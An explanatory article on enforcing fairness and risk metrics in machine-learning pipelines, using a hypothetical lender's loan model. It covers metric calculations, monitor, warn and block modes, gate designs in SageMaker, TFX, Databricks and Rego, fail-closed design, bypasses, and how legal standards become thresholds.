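# Enforcing fairness and risk metrics in machine-learning pipelines: monitoring, warning and blocking

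## What it means to enforce a fairness or risk metric

Lenders, employers, hospitals and police forces use machine-learning models to make or support decisions about people. Before releasing such a model, a team measures its accuracy and may also measure whether it treats some groups of people worse than others or could cause other harm. A fairness metric is a number that compares a model's results across groups, such as women and men. A risk metric is a number that measures some other hazard, such as the model leaking personal data it was trained on.

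Enforcing a metric means attaching a consequence to its value. The team adds a check to the training pipeline, the automated sequence of steps that turns data into a working model. The check compares the metric's measured value with a limit, called the threshold. When the check fails, the pipeline can record the failure, alert someone, or stop.

The comparison belongs in the pipeline because a single measurement goes out of date. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) describes a credit model that passes a fairness audit at launch. When the lender retrains it six months later, overall accuracy, which the business dashboard tracks, holds steady, but the gap between groups grows past the level that would have blocked the launch. No alert fires, because nobody measures the gap continuously. A pipeline check that runs at every retraining would catch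 this. It would miss Narla's other case, in which the lender starts serving a different region without changing the model. Catching that requires running the same check on live decisions.

### One loan model, stage by stage

A hypothetical lender uses a model to approve or refuse personal loan applications and retrains it every month. Google Cloud's *MLOps*, a guide to running machine learning in production, divides the work into eight steps: data extraction, analysis, preparation, training, evaluation, validation, serving and monitoring.

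The lender's pipeline begins by pulling recent applications and repayment records from its databases. It compares them with a schema, a description of the expected columns and values. If the income column is empty, the pipeline should stop before any training so that the data team can investigate. Otherwise, it cleans the records and splits them into training, validation and test sets. Training fits candidate models to the training set. Evaluation runs the best candidate on the test set, which has not been used until then, and computes the metrics.

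Most checks happen during validation. The pipeline compares the new model with fixed limits and with a baseline, usually the model now in production. Google Cloud adds a comparison across segments of the data, since a new model can beat the old one overall while its accuracy varies widely from region to region. A fairness check makes the same comparison across groups of people.

A model that passes goes into the model registry, which stores trained versions with their evaluation results and approval status. The lender deploys an approved version from the registry to process real applications and monitors it from then on. Each pipeline run also records the version of the pipeline code, who or what started the run, the settings, the location of the data, the metrics, and a pointer to the previous model in case the lender has to go back to it. Without this record, a failed check is hard to act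 on because nobody can tell which model failed on which data.

### Three fairness metrics from one table

Suppose the lender tests the model from the March retraining on 1,000 past applicants, 600 from group A and 400 from group B. A positive prediction means approval. In the table, we assume the lender knows who would have repaid, although a real lender learns this only for the loans it granted.

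| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 414 | 224 |
| Would repay, refused | 36 | 56 |
| Would default, approved | 36 | 24 |
| Would default, refused | 114 | 96 |
| **Approval rate** | 450/600 = 0.75 | 248/400 = 0.62 |
| **True positive rate** (approved, among those who would repay) | 414/450 = 0.92 | 224/280 = 0.80 |
| **False positive rate** (approved, among those who would default) | 36/150 = 0.24 | 24/120 = 0.20 |

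The demographic parity difference is the gap in approval rates. With more than two groups it runs from the highest rate to the lowest, as Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, part of the manual of an open-source fairness toolkit, defines it:

Demographic parity difference = highest approval rate − lowest approval rate = 0.75 − 0.62 = **0.13**

The difference in approval rates between two groups does not depend on who repays. A lender could bring it to zero by choosing applicants carefully in group A and at random in group B, as long as it approved the same share of each group.

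The equalized odds difference does take repayment into account. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* computes the gap in true positive rates and the gap in false positive rates, and keeps the larger:

Equalized odds difference = max(0.92 − 0.80, 0.24 − 0.20) = max(0.12, 0.04) = **0.12**

The larger gap here is among people who would have repaid, of whom the model refuses 20% in group B and 8% in group A. The metric is only as reliable as the repayment labels. If past defaults in group B reflect worse loan terms, the metric still counts those borrowers as people who would not have repaid.

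The disparate impact ratio uses the approval rates again, as a quotient:

Disparate impact ratio = approval rate of B ÷ approval rate of A = 0.62 ÷ 0.75 = **0.83**

Conventions differ on which group's rate is the numerator. Fairlearn divides the lowest rate by the highest, so its ratio never exceeds 1. Narla fixes the two groups in advance, so the ratio can exceed 1, and whether a high or low ratio is bad depends on what the model predicts. If the lender's engineers had coded refusal as the positive prediction, the rates would be 0.25 for A and 0.38 for B. Dividing B's rate by A's would give 1.52, which would pass a check that flags only values below 0.8. Fairlearn's ratio would be 0.66, which would fail the same check. The decisions about applicants are the same whichever outcome is coded as positive, and the demographic parity difference is 0.13 either way.

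The choice of limit matters as much as the choice of formula. Narla treats a demographic parity difference below 0.1 and a ratio of at least 0.8 as research conventions. The March model fails the first test and passes the second, although both use the same two approval rates. The pipeline in *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026) is stricter and blocks deployment if either of two fairness gaps, one of them the demographic parity difference, exceeds 0.05. When groups repay at different rates, improving one metric can also worsen another. All three metrics would change by a few hundredths on another sample of 1,000 applicants.

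A team can measure some disparities before training a model. Google Cloud's *Introduction to model evaluation for fairness* separates metrics of the data from metrics of the model's predictions. In the lender's test data, 75% of group A and 70% of group B would repay, a difference of 0.05 that is already in the data. The approval gap is 0.13, more than twice as large, and the model accounts for the increase.

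### Risk metrics other than fairness

Robustness is how well a model's output holds up when its input changes slightly. To measure it, the lender could alter every applicant's stated income by 1% and count how many decisions change. *ComplAI* (De, Panchanan and Gudipudi, 2022) instead looks for the smallest change to a person's data that reverses the decision. In one of its examples, an applicant with a monthly income of $5,000 is refused, and an otherwise identical applicant with $7,000 is accepted. The software scores a model on robustness, fairness and several other properties, then combines the scores into one "trust factor". This combined score suits comparisons between candidate models, but it works less well for a gate (a check whose failure stops the pipeline) because it can stay high while one component drops.

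Data drift is a change in the inputs between training and use. A common measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest distance between the cumulative distributions of two samples:

D = max over x of |F_training(x) − F_live(x)|

where F(x) is the share of the sample at or below x. If 40% of applicants in the training data earned $3,000 a month or less and 65% of this month's applicants do, the distance at $3,000 is 0.25, so D is at least 0.25. *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* sets the limit at 0.20 and responds to a breach by retraining. Drift is a warning sign more than a harm in itself, because a model can go on predicting well for a changed population. The choice of measure also affects what a team sees. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reviewed 44 studies, and one of these, by Lewis and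 colleagues, found that some drift measures give an early indication of change while others build up steadier evidence of lasting decline.

To measure privacy leakage before training, a team can estimate how easily someone could re-identify individuals in the data. Nirujan and colleagues describe a data-inspection tool that computes a score for this risk. After training, the team can attack its own model and record how often the attack correctly determines whether an applicant's record was in the training set.

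Language models produce text and have no approval rate, so a team typically runs a fixed set of prompts and reports the share of answers that a human rater or a second model judges harmful or false. For example, 18 bad answers to 2,000 prompts is a rate of 0.9%. This rate depends on the prompts and the judge as well as the model, so a 1% threshold keeps the same meaning only if the prompts and the judge stay the same.

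Anything that a team can measure on every run can become a check. *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future* (Catapang, 2026), for example, proposes gates for carbon and water budgets alongside those for safety and fairness.

### One failed check in three modes

The March model has a demographic parity difference of 0.13. If the lender's threshold is 0.10, the check fails, and the check's mode determines what happens next.

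General software already had these modes. In Kubernetes, a system for running applications across many servers, *Validating Admission Policy* lets an administrator attach any of three actions to a rule. "Audit" logs a failure (monitor), "Warn" reports it to whoever made the request (warn), and "Deny" refuses the request (block).

In **monitor mode**, the lender's pipeline records the model version, the data, the value of 0.13, the limit of 0.10 and the verdict, then registers and deploys the March model. Nobody learns of the failure until someone opens the dashboard or an auditor asks. The only benefit of this mode is the record, which many teams lack. Nirujan and colleagues report a study in which Foalem and colleagues examined 85 open-source projects that use responsible-AI libraries such as Fairlearn. The developers mostly logged ordinary technical information and rarely logged fairness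 measures.

**Warn mode** also sends a message. Kubernetes returns a warning to the person or program that made the request, but a monthly retraining may start automatically, with nobody there to read it. The lender therefore has to name a recipient, such as the credit-risk manager, who gets an email with the number and a link to the run. The March model still goes live. The manager may withdraw it that day, or may have forty similar emails and do nothing. The log records the failure and the alert, but it includes the manager's response only if the lender requires one in writing.

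In **block mode**, a violation stops the run at the check. AWS's *Baseline calculation, drift detection and lifecycle with ClarifyCheck and QualityCheck steps* describes how this works on Amazon's cloud service. The bias check compares the new model with the baseline of the last approved version. If it finds a violation, the step fails and leaves a file listing the violations, the pipeline stops, and the new model does not enter the registry. At the lender, the developers find a failed run and no new version. The March model is held until a corrected version passes or someone with authority grants an exception, which is a recorded, time-limited permission to proceed.

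A block keeps the February model deciding applications, and that model may be worse than the new one. If February's gap was 0.16, the block leaves group B with the more unequal of the two models. A check against a fixed limit does not detect this, so the lender also has to look at the baseline.

The same software can often run in more than one mode. In SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning platform, the bias check has a setting called `fail_on_violation`, which is true by default. If a team sets it to false, the check still runs, but a violation no longer fails the pipeline step. Because this one setting switches the check from blocking to monitoring, deciding who may change it is a matter of governance as much as engineering.

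### Reporting a number and acting on it

Much of what organisations call responsible AI is documentation. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the best-known form, the model card, a one- to two-page record that accompanies a released model. A card lists the model's intended uses and its performance by group and by combinations such as age and race. The lender's card for March would show both approval rates and the gap of 0.13. A regulator, a customer or a rival developer could learn a good deal from it, but the model would still go into service because no step in the pipeline depends on the card's contents.

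Like a model card, monitor mode only leaves a record. But the pipeline writes this record automatically at every run, checking the metric against a limit set beforehand, whereas people usually write model cards by hand after development. Nirujan and colleagues found that such documents quickly go out of date as the data, code and settings change. Warn mode gives a person the chance to act. Only block mode enforces the limit without a further human decision. Catapang makes the same distinction, proposing thresholds that determine whether a model is promoted or rolled back.

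Some gates fall between the two. For example, a pipeline can refuse any model without a completed model card. This gate checks only that the card is complete, so a model whose card reports a gap of 0.40 would still pass.

Conditions of this kind grew out of checklists. In 2017, *The ML Test Score*, by Breck, Cai and colleagues, gave teams at Google 28 tests of readiness for production. A team earned half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point for automating it. One test checked whether predictions differed between groups of users. Another required an automated system to "bless" or veto each new model based on its quality, not its fairness. Fairness toolkits such as Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360 compared results between groups, but as static reports on a single evaluation. Google built the veto into its pipeline software, TFX. TensorFlow's *The Evaluator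 TFX Pipeline Component* describes a step that marks a sufficiently good model as blessed, and *The Pusher TFX Pipeline Component* describes a deployment step that relies on that mark. A team can make fairness a condition of deployment by adding a fairness limit to the evaluation. By 2026, Nirujan and colleagues had found many designs for such gates, covering fairness, privacy and legal compliance, but far fewer studies that had tested one over time in production.

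## How a failed check stops a pipeline

In block mode, one program records that the lender's March model failed, and a later program reads that record and deploys nothing. The full sequence has five steps:

1. The evaluation job runs the model on the test set and computes the metrics.
2. The job writes the metrics to a file, together with a hash of the model. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if the contents change.
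3. The check reads the file and compares each metric with its threshold.
4. The check writes a verdict, pass or fail, along with the measured value, the threshold and the hash.
5. The deployment step looks for the verdict and stops unless it finds a pass for this exact model.

In pseudocode, with a limit of 0.10 on the demographic parity difference:

```
# Evaluation job
gap = demographic_parity_difference(model, test_set)
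write("metrics.json", model_hash = hash(model), gap = gap)

# Check
m = read("metrics.json")
passed = m exists
         and m.model_hash == hash(model)
         and m.gap is a number
         and m.gap <= 0.10
write("verdict.json", model_hash = hash(model),
      gap = m.gap, limit = 0.10, passed = passed)

# Deployment step
v = read("verdict.json")
if v exists and v.model_hash == hash(model) and v.passed:
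    deploy(model)
else:
    stop("No pass on record for this model")
```

For March the gap is 0.13, so `passed` is false and the pipeline stops at the last line. The hash comparisons prevent the March model from being deployed using February's passing result. In monitor and warn modes, the deployment step would ignore the result, and in warn mode the check would also send a message.

Some software stops the run earlier, in the check itself. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source toolkit, developed by the first author's company, that reads its rules from a file. Each rule names a metric, a comparison operator, a threshold and an enforcement mode. The toolkit computes the metric, compares it with the threshold and writes a finding of "satisfied" or "not-satisfied". If the rule's mode is "block", a failure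 raises an exception, an error that halts the program.

An exception stops every later step in the same run but doesn't affect a deployment that someone starts separately. A deployment step that requires a passed check covers that case too, as long as every deployment goes through it, so the lender has reason to use both.

A gate can also set thresholds for several metrics at once. *TIMEGATE* (2026) used census income data to test a gate that required an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that combines missed cases and false alarms) of at least 0.70 and a demographic parity difference of at most 0.15. One of the five training runs had a difference of 0.189 and triggered the fallback.

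### Four positions for a check

A team can place a check on the data before training, on checkpoints during training, before registration or before deployment. An earlier check saves more computing time but has less to measure. Suppose a pipeline spends 1 hour preparing data, 10 hours training, 1 hour evaluating and 4 hours on a trial in a copy of the production system.

| Position of the failed check | Compute saved | What the check cannot yet measure |
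|---|---|---|
| On data, before training | 15 of 16 hours | Anything the model does |
| On a checkpoint, 4 hours into training | 11 hours | The finished model |
| Before registration, after evaluation | 4 hours | The model inside the production system |
| Before deployment, after the trial | None | Results for real applicants over time |

The saving matters a great deal for a language model that trains for weeks, but hardly at all for a loan model that trains in minutes.

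A data check can catch missing records, unbalanced groups and disparities in past outcomes. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues ran three data checks on 1,000 German credit records. The disparate impact ratio for age was 0.286, below the minimum of 0.50. This failure would have halted training in block mode, but the run continued, and the developers reweighted the training records to reduce the disparity between women and men. The finished model had a demographic parity difference of 0.012 for gender, within the limit of 0.10. The age disparity remained because the weights addressed only gender.

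A strict data check could therefore stop a run whose training step would have corrected the problem. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues list a gender ratio of 0.818 in their results table, which passes just above the minimum of 0.80. But they also report positive rates of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men, which give a ratio of 0.787 and would fail. A team that corrects disparities during training can run the data check on the reweighted records, or leave the blocking decision to a check on the model.

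**On checkpoints.** A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, sets conditions that a checkpoint must meet before a team adopts it, and gives each condition its own response to failure:

- If the test has fewer than 500 examples, the team evaluates again.
- If more than about 5% of outputs have formatting errors, the gate blocks the checkpoint.
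- If the model's outputs have become unusually uniform, the gate requires a further test, because uniformity alone does not prove that anything is wrong.
- If the test score has risen while the model has drifted far from its starting point, the gate blocks the checkpoint, since the two together are suspicious.

Running such tests during training also shows whether the run is worth continuing. But a fairness gap halfway through training may narrow or widen by the end, so the finished model still needs to be checked even if a checkpoint passed.

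**Before registration.** This is the earliest point at which the three fairness metrics describe the model that the lender would use. A loan model typically produces a score, and the lender approves applicants above a cut-off, so the metrics also depend on that cut-off. If the evaluation job uses a cut-off of 0.5 and production uses 0.6, the approval rates will differ from those in the metric file, and the gap between groups may differ too.

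**Before deployment.** A check at this stage can test the model together with its production settings. It is also necessary when a team retrains the model on the way to production. Databricks, a data and machine-learning platform, generally recommends moving the pipeline's code from development to production and training the production model there. The checks in development tested a different model, so the recommended workflow validates the new one as well.

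### TFX: a deployment step that needs a blessing

In TFX (TensorFlow Extended), the Evaluator component issues a verdict on the model, called a "blessing", and a separate component, the Pusher, deploys or blocks the model based on that verdict. A tutorial from TensorFlow (2021) shows both steps with a small model that identifies penguin species.

A component called the Resolver first finds a baseline, the most recently blessed model, and passes it to the Evaluator. The Evaluator applies two thresholds. The new model's accuracy must be at least 0.6, and it must not be lower than the baseline's by more than a negligible margin. The Evaluator writes a file named `BLESSED` or `NOT_BLESSED`, and the Pusher copies the model to the production directory only if it is blessed. On the first run there is no baseline, so the Evaluator applies only the first threshold.

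The tutorial's settings would be a poor template for a fairness gate. The Evaluator computes accuracy for each species but applies the thresholds only to the whole dataset. The rarest of the three species makes up at most a third of the data, so on the first run a model could misidentify every penguin of that species, classify all the others correctly and still receive a blessing. The per-species results would only be recorded in the evaluation report, which amounts to monitor mode.

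In the TensorFlow guide to the Evaluator, the team attaches thresholds to a metric, and the Evaluator then checks them on every slice of the data that the team has defined. If the lender required a true positive rate of at least 0.85 in each group, group A would pass at 0.92 and group B would fail at 0.80. This requirement does not limit the gap between the groups. To enforce a maximum demographic parity difference of 0.10, the lender would have to add that metric.

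The block also depends on one line of the pipeline's code, which passes the Evaluator's blessing to the Pusher. The tutorial builds on a simpler pipeline that deploys models without an Evaluator, so a Pusher can work without a blessing. If a developer adds an Evaluator but leaves out that line, the pipeline will write `NOT_BLESSED` for a failing model and deploy it anyway.

### SageMaker: three settings that determine the mode

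Amazon SageMaker's bias check, the ClarifyCheck step, combines the verdict and the stop. It can examine the training data before training or the model's predictions afterwards. Three settings control what it does:

- `skip_check` turns off the comparison with the baseline. The default is false.
- `fail_on_violation` determines whether a violation fails the step. The default is true.
- `register_new_baseline` determines whether the new measurements replace the old baseline for later comparisons. The default is false.

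Together they give eight combinations, which reduce to six because `fail_on_violation` has nothing to act on when the step skips the comparison.

| `skip_check` | `fail_on_violation` | `register_new_baseline` | Mode | Baseline passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | True | False | Block | Old |
| False | True | True | Block | New, if the model passes |
| False | False | False | Monitor | Old |
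| False | False | True | Monitor | New, even after a violation |
| True | Either | False | Off | Old |
| True | Either | True | Off | New, without any comparison |

AWS documentation confirms the rows for block and off. The step calculates new baselines even when the check is off, so an unchecked run leaves files that look much like those of a checked run. The SageMaker reference lists `fail_on_violation` and its default but doesn't describe what happens when it is false. The monitor rows are therefore an inference from the setting's name, and a team should confirm them by running a model that it knows will fail.

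None of the three settings sends a message, so no combination of them gives warn mode. According to AWS's *ClarifyCheckStepMetadata*, when the step finds a violation, it records the location of a violation report. To get warn mode, the lender could set `fail_on_violation` to false and add a step that emails this report to the credit-risk manager.

Replacing the baseline is risky in the fourth and sixth rows, because a worse model can become the standard for the next one. The one safeguard is that later runs can use the new baseline only after someone approves the model version in the registry.

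The comparison also needs a baseline, which the first model doesn't have. The lender can skip the check on that run or supply its own baseline file, which takes priority over any baseline in the registry. SageMaker can enforce a fixed limit more directly, with a condition step. AWS's *Orchestrate Jobs to Train and Evaluate Models with Amazon SageMaker Pipelines* shows one that reads the model's accuracy and sends the run either to registration or to a "fail step", which ends it. The same pattern would work with a limit of 0.10 on demographic parity difference.

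### Databricks: a human approval task

Databricks registers a new model before validating it. If the validation checks pass, the pipeline gives the model version the alias "Challenger". If they fail, the process ends, and the team can set up a notification for this. The failed version stays in the registry, where data scientists can load it to find out what went wrong. A later step compares the Challenger with the current production model, the "Champion". If the Challenger does at least as well, the pipeline moves the Champion alias to it. The production system loads whichever version has that alias.

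A team can require human approval in a deployment job, a series of tasks that takes one model version towards production. Databricks' *approval*, a short program for one of these tasks, checks the model version for a particular tag. If the tag is missing or has any value other than "approved", the program raises an exception and the job stops. If the approver forgets the request, the old model therefore stays in place.

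The program checks only the tag's value, not the metrics or who set the tag, so someone could approve a model with a gap of 0.40 without opening its results. To prevent this, the lender could run an automated check before the approval task and limit who can edit the tag. It could also limit who can move the Champion alias, since anyone who can move it can change the production model without running the job. Databricks advises that data scientists should normally have no write access to the production environment.

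### Rules in a policy engine

In the designs so far, each pipeline contains its own rules. An organisation with fifty models may prefer to keep the rules in one place, so that a compliance team can review them and change a limit once. It can do this with policy as code, which means writing the rules in a form that a program can evaluate, and testing and versioning them like other software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the Open Policy Agent, a widely used open-source program for this purpose. A pipeline sends it facts in JSON, a common text format for data, and it returns a decision based on rules written in a language called Rego.

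The lender's rule could look like this:

```rego
package lender.promotion

default allow := false

allow if {
    input.metrics.model_hash == input.model_hash
    is_number(input.metrics.parity_gap)
    input.metrics.parity_gap <= 0.10
}
```

The answer is "allow" only if all three lines in the braces are true. For the March model the last line is false, so the answer defaults to no. It also defaults to no if the gap is missing from the input. The `is_number` line is needed because some programs write `null` when a calculation fails. Rego ranks `null` below every number, so without that line a failed calculation would count as a gap smaller than 0.10.

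*Agentic process evidence* (2026) explains that the Open Policy Agent only returns a decision, and the pipeline has to supply the facts and enforce the result. If the evaluation job reports 0.09 by mistake, the engine will allow the model. A rule of this kind also cannot answer questions that require more than comparing recorded values, such as whether a code change meets a requirement written in ordinary prose.

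In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) wrote 43 criteria based on the EU's AI Act and ran them in the Open Policy Agent before deployment, at the deployment gate and during use. For one company's advisory chatbot, the pre-deployment tests added about 45 minutes to the pipeline. Deliberate attacks on the chatbot took 32 of those minutes, and a team can run them separately while the deployment is on hold.

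Nirujan and colleagues describe three other designs that tie such rules to a model's progress. *From Policy to Pipeline* (Butt, Iqbal and Arshad, 2026) describes a pipeline that evaluates rules during data preparation, training, validation, release and operation. A model advances only when the required evidence exists and satisfies the rules, and the pipeline keeps signed records of that evidence.

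Nweke and Yeng (2026) focus on where the rules come from, linking each legal obligation to a technical control, an executable check and the evidence the check produces. For example, the lender might have a legal obligation to look for bias. The control could be a limit on the approval gap, the Rego rule above would check that limit, and the verdict file would be the evidence. An auditor could follow these links from the law to the March result. The deployment gate can block a model if its evidence is missing or unverifiable.

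GovernAI (2025) adds responses for models that are already in the registry or in use. It checks rules at registration, validation and deployment, and a violation can trigger quarantine or revocation. Quarantine prevents anyone from deploying a model version, while revocation withdraws permission the model already had. If the lender found a mistake in February's evaluation, revoking the February model would help the people it was still assessing, provided that the lender had an older model or human staff to take over. Blocking only the March model would leave the February model in use.

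### When the result is missing

An evaluation job can crash, run late or produce a file that the check cannot read. A fail-closed gate treats all of these as failures, while a fail-open gate lets the model through unless the check has recorded a definite failure.

The difference can come down to how a developer phrases the rule. The lender's Rego rule lists the conditions for allowing a model. A developer might instead write a rule for denying one:

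```rego
deny if input.metrics.parity_gap > 0.10
```

Both rules stop the March model when its gap is 0.13. But if the gap is missing, the second rule produces no denial, and a pipeline that deploys unless it receives a denial will deploy the model.

Ordinary program code has a similar problem. Suppose a test set for a new region contains nobody from group B. The approval rate for that group is zero divided by zero, which many programs store as the special value "not a number". The gap in approval rates between groups then takes the same value, and any comparison of size with it is false. A check that fails the model when the gap is greater than 0.10 will therefore pass it, while a check that passes the model only when the gap is at most 0.10 will fail it.

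Failing closed has drawbacks. *RAGWarrant* (2026), which describes gates for systems that look up documents before answering questions, notes that a cautious gate can keep an expensive baseline in service or delay a useful change. Its software records how often it blocks and promotes changes so that a team can see these effects. For the lender, a crashed evaluation job would mean another month with the February model, which is usually tolerable because that model already works. Failing closed on live decisions would be more disruptive because a broken monitoring tool could stop all loan processing.

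### Accidental bypasses

A gate that works as designed can still miss a change that reaches production by another route. The chatbot that Paul and Nandy studied answers questions using a collection of 84,000 documents. Its owner rebuilt the collection every week without reassessing the system, because the model had not changed. Over three rebuilds in six weeks, the rate of made-up answers on a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1%. Staff also edited the chatbot's standing instructions three times without triggering a review. Paul and Nandy's software detects a new document collection by comparing its hash with the one from the last assessment. The lender could do the same with its approval cut-off and every other setting that affects decisions.

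An engineer rushing to fix an outage can also bypass every check in the pipeline by copying a model file straight to the production server. Restricting write access to that server helps, as does having the server confirm that a model has a valid pass before loading it.

A team can skip a check temporarily and forget to restore it. SageMaker accepts a pipeline variable for `skip_check`, so a team can let whoever starts a run decide whether to skip the check. AWS suggests skipping it when a team retrains a model in response to a violation that monitoring found in production. The old baseline may no longer be a sensible comparison, but skipping the check leaves the replacement model unchecked when the team already knows that something is wrong. If nobody changes the setting back, later runs will also skip the comparison without raising an error.

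Spelling mistakes can have the same effect. Under the rule format that Cilla Ugarte and colleagues propose, software ignores properties it does not recognise, so that older versions can read newer files. If someone types `enforcment_mode: block`, the software may ignore the instruction to block and apply its default instead. A validator that rejects unknown property names would catch the error before the rule took effect.

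Finally, a check may run every time but be unable to fail. *SWE-Prometheus* (2026), which measures how well AI models improve the engineering practices of software projects, reports this problem in its own data. In projects whose tests were empty or absent, no test could detect a breaking change, so the benchmark does not count a low breakage rate there as evidence of safety. The lender can check its gate for this problem by submitting a model with a known gap of 0.40, then a good model with its metric file deleted. A fail-closed gate in block mode should stop both.

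## Turning a policy or a law into a metric and a threshold

Suppose the lender's policy requires its loan model to treat women and men fairly. The gate enforces this policy with one comparison, such as `parity_gap <= 0.10`. To write that comparison, someone has to choose a metric, the groups to compare, the data to measure it on and a threshold. The policy doesn't specify any of these, and each can change whether a model passes.

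### Two metrics that cannot both hold

A group's base rate is the share of its members who would repay. In the March test data the base rates were close, at 75% for group A and 70% for group B. Suppose instead that they were 50% and 30%. The approved applicants in each group include some people who would repay and some who would default, so

approval rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

where p is the base rate, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate. Equalized odds holds exactly when both groups have the same TPR and the same FPR. The difference between their approval rates is then

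(0.50 − 0.30) × (TPR − FPR) = 0.20 × (TPR − FPR)

Demographic parity requires this difference to be zero, which happens only if TPR equals FPR. A model with equal rates is as likely to approve someone who would default as someone who would repay, so its decisions carry no information about repayment. Any informative model therefore violates at least one of the two requirements.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved a related result about tools that predict whether defendants will commit another crime. It concerns predictive parity, which in lending would mean that approved applicants repay at the same rate in every group. If PPV (positive predictive value) stands for that repayment rate, the definitions imply that

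FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

When two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the model approves nobody who would default. A similar conflict between metrics was behind a public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in US courts. The news organisation ProPublica reported that the score wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. The score's developer, Northpointe, replied that a high score predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. Both statements could be true because the two groups' measured reoffending rates differed.

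The conflict can determine whether a model passes a gate. In an example with 1,000 applicants from each group, 50% of group A and 30% of group B would repay. The model approves 450 of the 500 applicants in group A who would repay and 100 of the 500 who would default. The table shows the results of applying three cut-offs to group B's scores.

| Cut-off for group B | Would repay, approved (of 300) | Would default, approved (of 700) | Demographic parity difference | Equalized odds difference | Gap in PPV |
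|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 225 | 50 | 0.275 | 0.15 | **0** |
| Middle | 270 | 140 | 0.14 | **0** | 0.16 |
| Lenient | 291 | 259 | **0** | 0.17 | 0.29 |

With a limit of 0.10, each cut-off passes on one metric and fails on the other two, although the model's scores never change. A team that chose its metric after seeing the results could pass any of them. (The example is only about the metrics. Using different cut-offs for women and men may itself be illegal discrimination.)

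Real gates allow some gap between groups, which softens the conflict. If the model approved 85% of repayers and 15% of defaulters in group A, and 90% and 20% in group B, the approval rates would be 50% and 41%. The model would pass limits of 0.10 on both demographic parity difference and equalized odds difference. Limits of 0.05 on both would be much harder to meet. Under the equalized odds limit, group B's TPR and FPR can each exceed group A's by at most 0.05, which narrows the approval gap by at most 0.05. The parity limit allows a remaining gap of 0.05. The groups' repayment rates differ by 0.20, so 0.20 × (TPR − FPR) can be at most 0.10, and TPR can exceed FPR by at most 0.5 in either group. The difference in this example is 0.7, so the two limits together would block every model that separates repayers from defaulters this well. A team can do this calculation before it sets its limits.

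The policy should therefore name the harm it is meant to prevent. If the lender is concerned that creditworthy people in one group are refused more often than in the other, it needs a metric based on the true positive rate. Demographic parity fits better if the lender wants to approve similar proportions of applicants from both groups, or if it distrusts its repayment labels.

### Groups and data

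A model can pass a fairness check on each characteristic separately and fail one on combinations of them. Suppose the lender has equal numbers of younger women, older women, younger men and older men. It approves 60% of younger women and older men, and 76% of older women and younger men. The approval rate is then 68% for women, men, younger applicants and older applicants alike. There is no gap by sex or by age, but there is a gap of 16 percentage points between the four combinations. The measured rates for combinations are less certain, though, because each combination contains fewer people.

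The lender also needs to know which group each applicant belongs to. In the EU, *Article 4a* of the amended AI Act makes an exception that lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

The available data can also limit the choice of metric. The lender can measure PPV directly from the loans it granted, but to compute the equalized odds difference, it has to estimate how many refused applicants would have repaid. The definition of default also affects every metric that uses repayment, because counting a loan as a default after one missed payment gives different base rates from counting it after 90 days of arrears.

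### Where the four-fifths rule comes from

The 0.80 limit on the disparate impact ratio comes from US employment practice. California's fair-employment agency used it in its 1972 guidelines, and four federal agencies adopted it in their 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of "adverse impact" if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

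Under the guidelines, a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on only a few people. The March model has a ratio of 0.83 and would pass a simple software check. But a 13-point gap among 1,000 applicants would almost never arise by chance, so an agency applying the guidelines could still investigate a hiring tool with these figures.

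A ratio below 0.80 does not settle a legal case either. Disparate impact is the legal theory that a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful because it falls more heavily on one group, even if nobody intended this. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment, an employer can respond to evidence of such an effect by showing that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. The person bringing the claim can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. The ratio a gate computes, such as 0.62 divided by 0.75, measures neither the business justification nor the availability of an alternative.

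*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) criticises the field of responsible AI for treating the four-fifths rule, one part of discrimination law, as if it were the whole. They argue that the resulting metric adds a judgement about what people ought to do that the original rule did not contain, and that popular fairness toolkits have increased the potential for harm by building the rule in. The criticism is right about any check that reports "disparate impact: pass", because the ratio cannot support that legal conclusion. It is weaker against a lender that adopts 0.80 as its own limit, explains why, and leaves the legal question to lawyers.

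Applying the four-fifths rule outside hiring also creates a numerical problem, because a ratio and a difference respond differently to the overall approval rate. If a lender approves 10% of one group and 7% of another, the ratio of 0.70 fails the rule, but the difference of 0.03 would pass most parity limits. If the approval rates are 95% and 84%, the ratio of 0.88 passes, but the difference of 0.11 fails a limit of 0.10.

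### The limits of 0.05 and 0.1

The usual limits on demographic parity difference, such as Narla's 0.1, come from research practice and not from law. The public demonstration of IBM's AIF360 toolkit also marks differences within 0.1 of zero as fair. The stricter limit of 0.05 matches the usual significance level in statistics, but a significance level limits how often a test finds a difference where none exists. A parity limit of 0.05 allows one group up to five fewer approvals per 100 applicants than another.

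Expressing a limit as a number of people makes the choice easier to discuss. If 10,000 people from group B apply each month, a gap of 0.10 in approval rates means 1,000 fewer approvals than at group A's rate, and a gap of 0.05 means 500 fewer. The lender's managers can debate whether they would defend either figure to a customer or a regulator, which is hard to do with "0.05" alone.

### Disparate impact in US law in 2026

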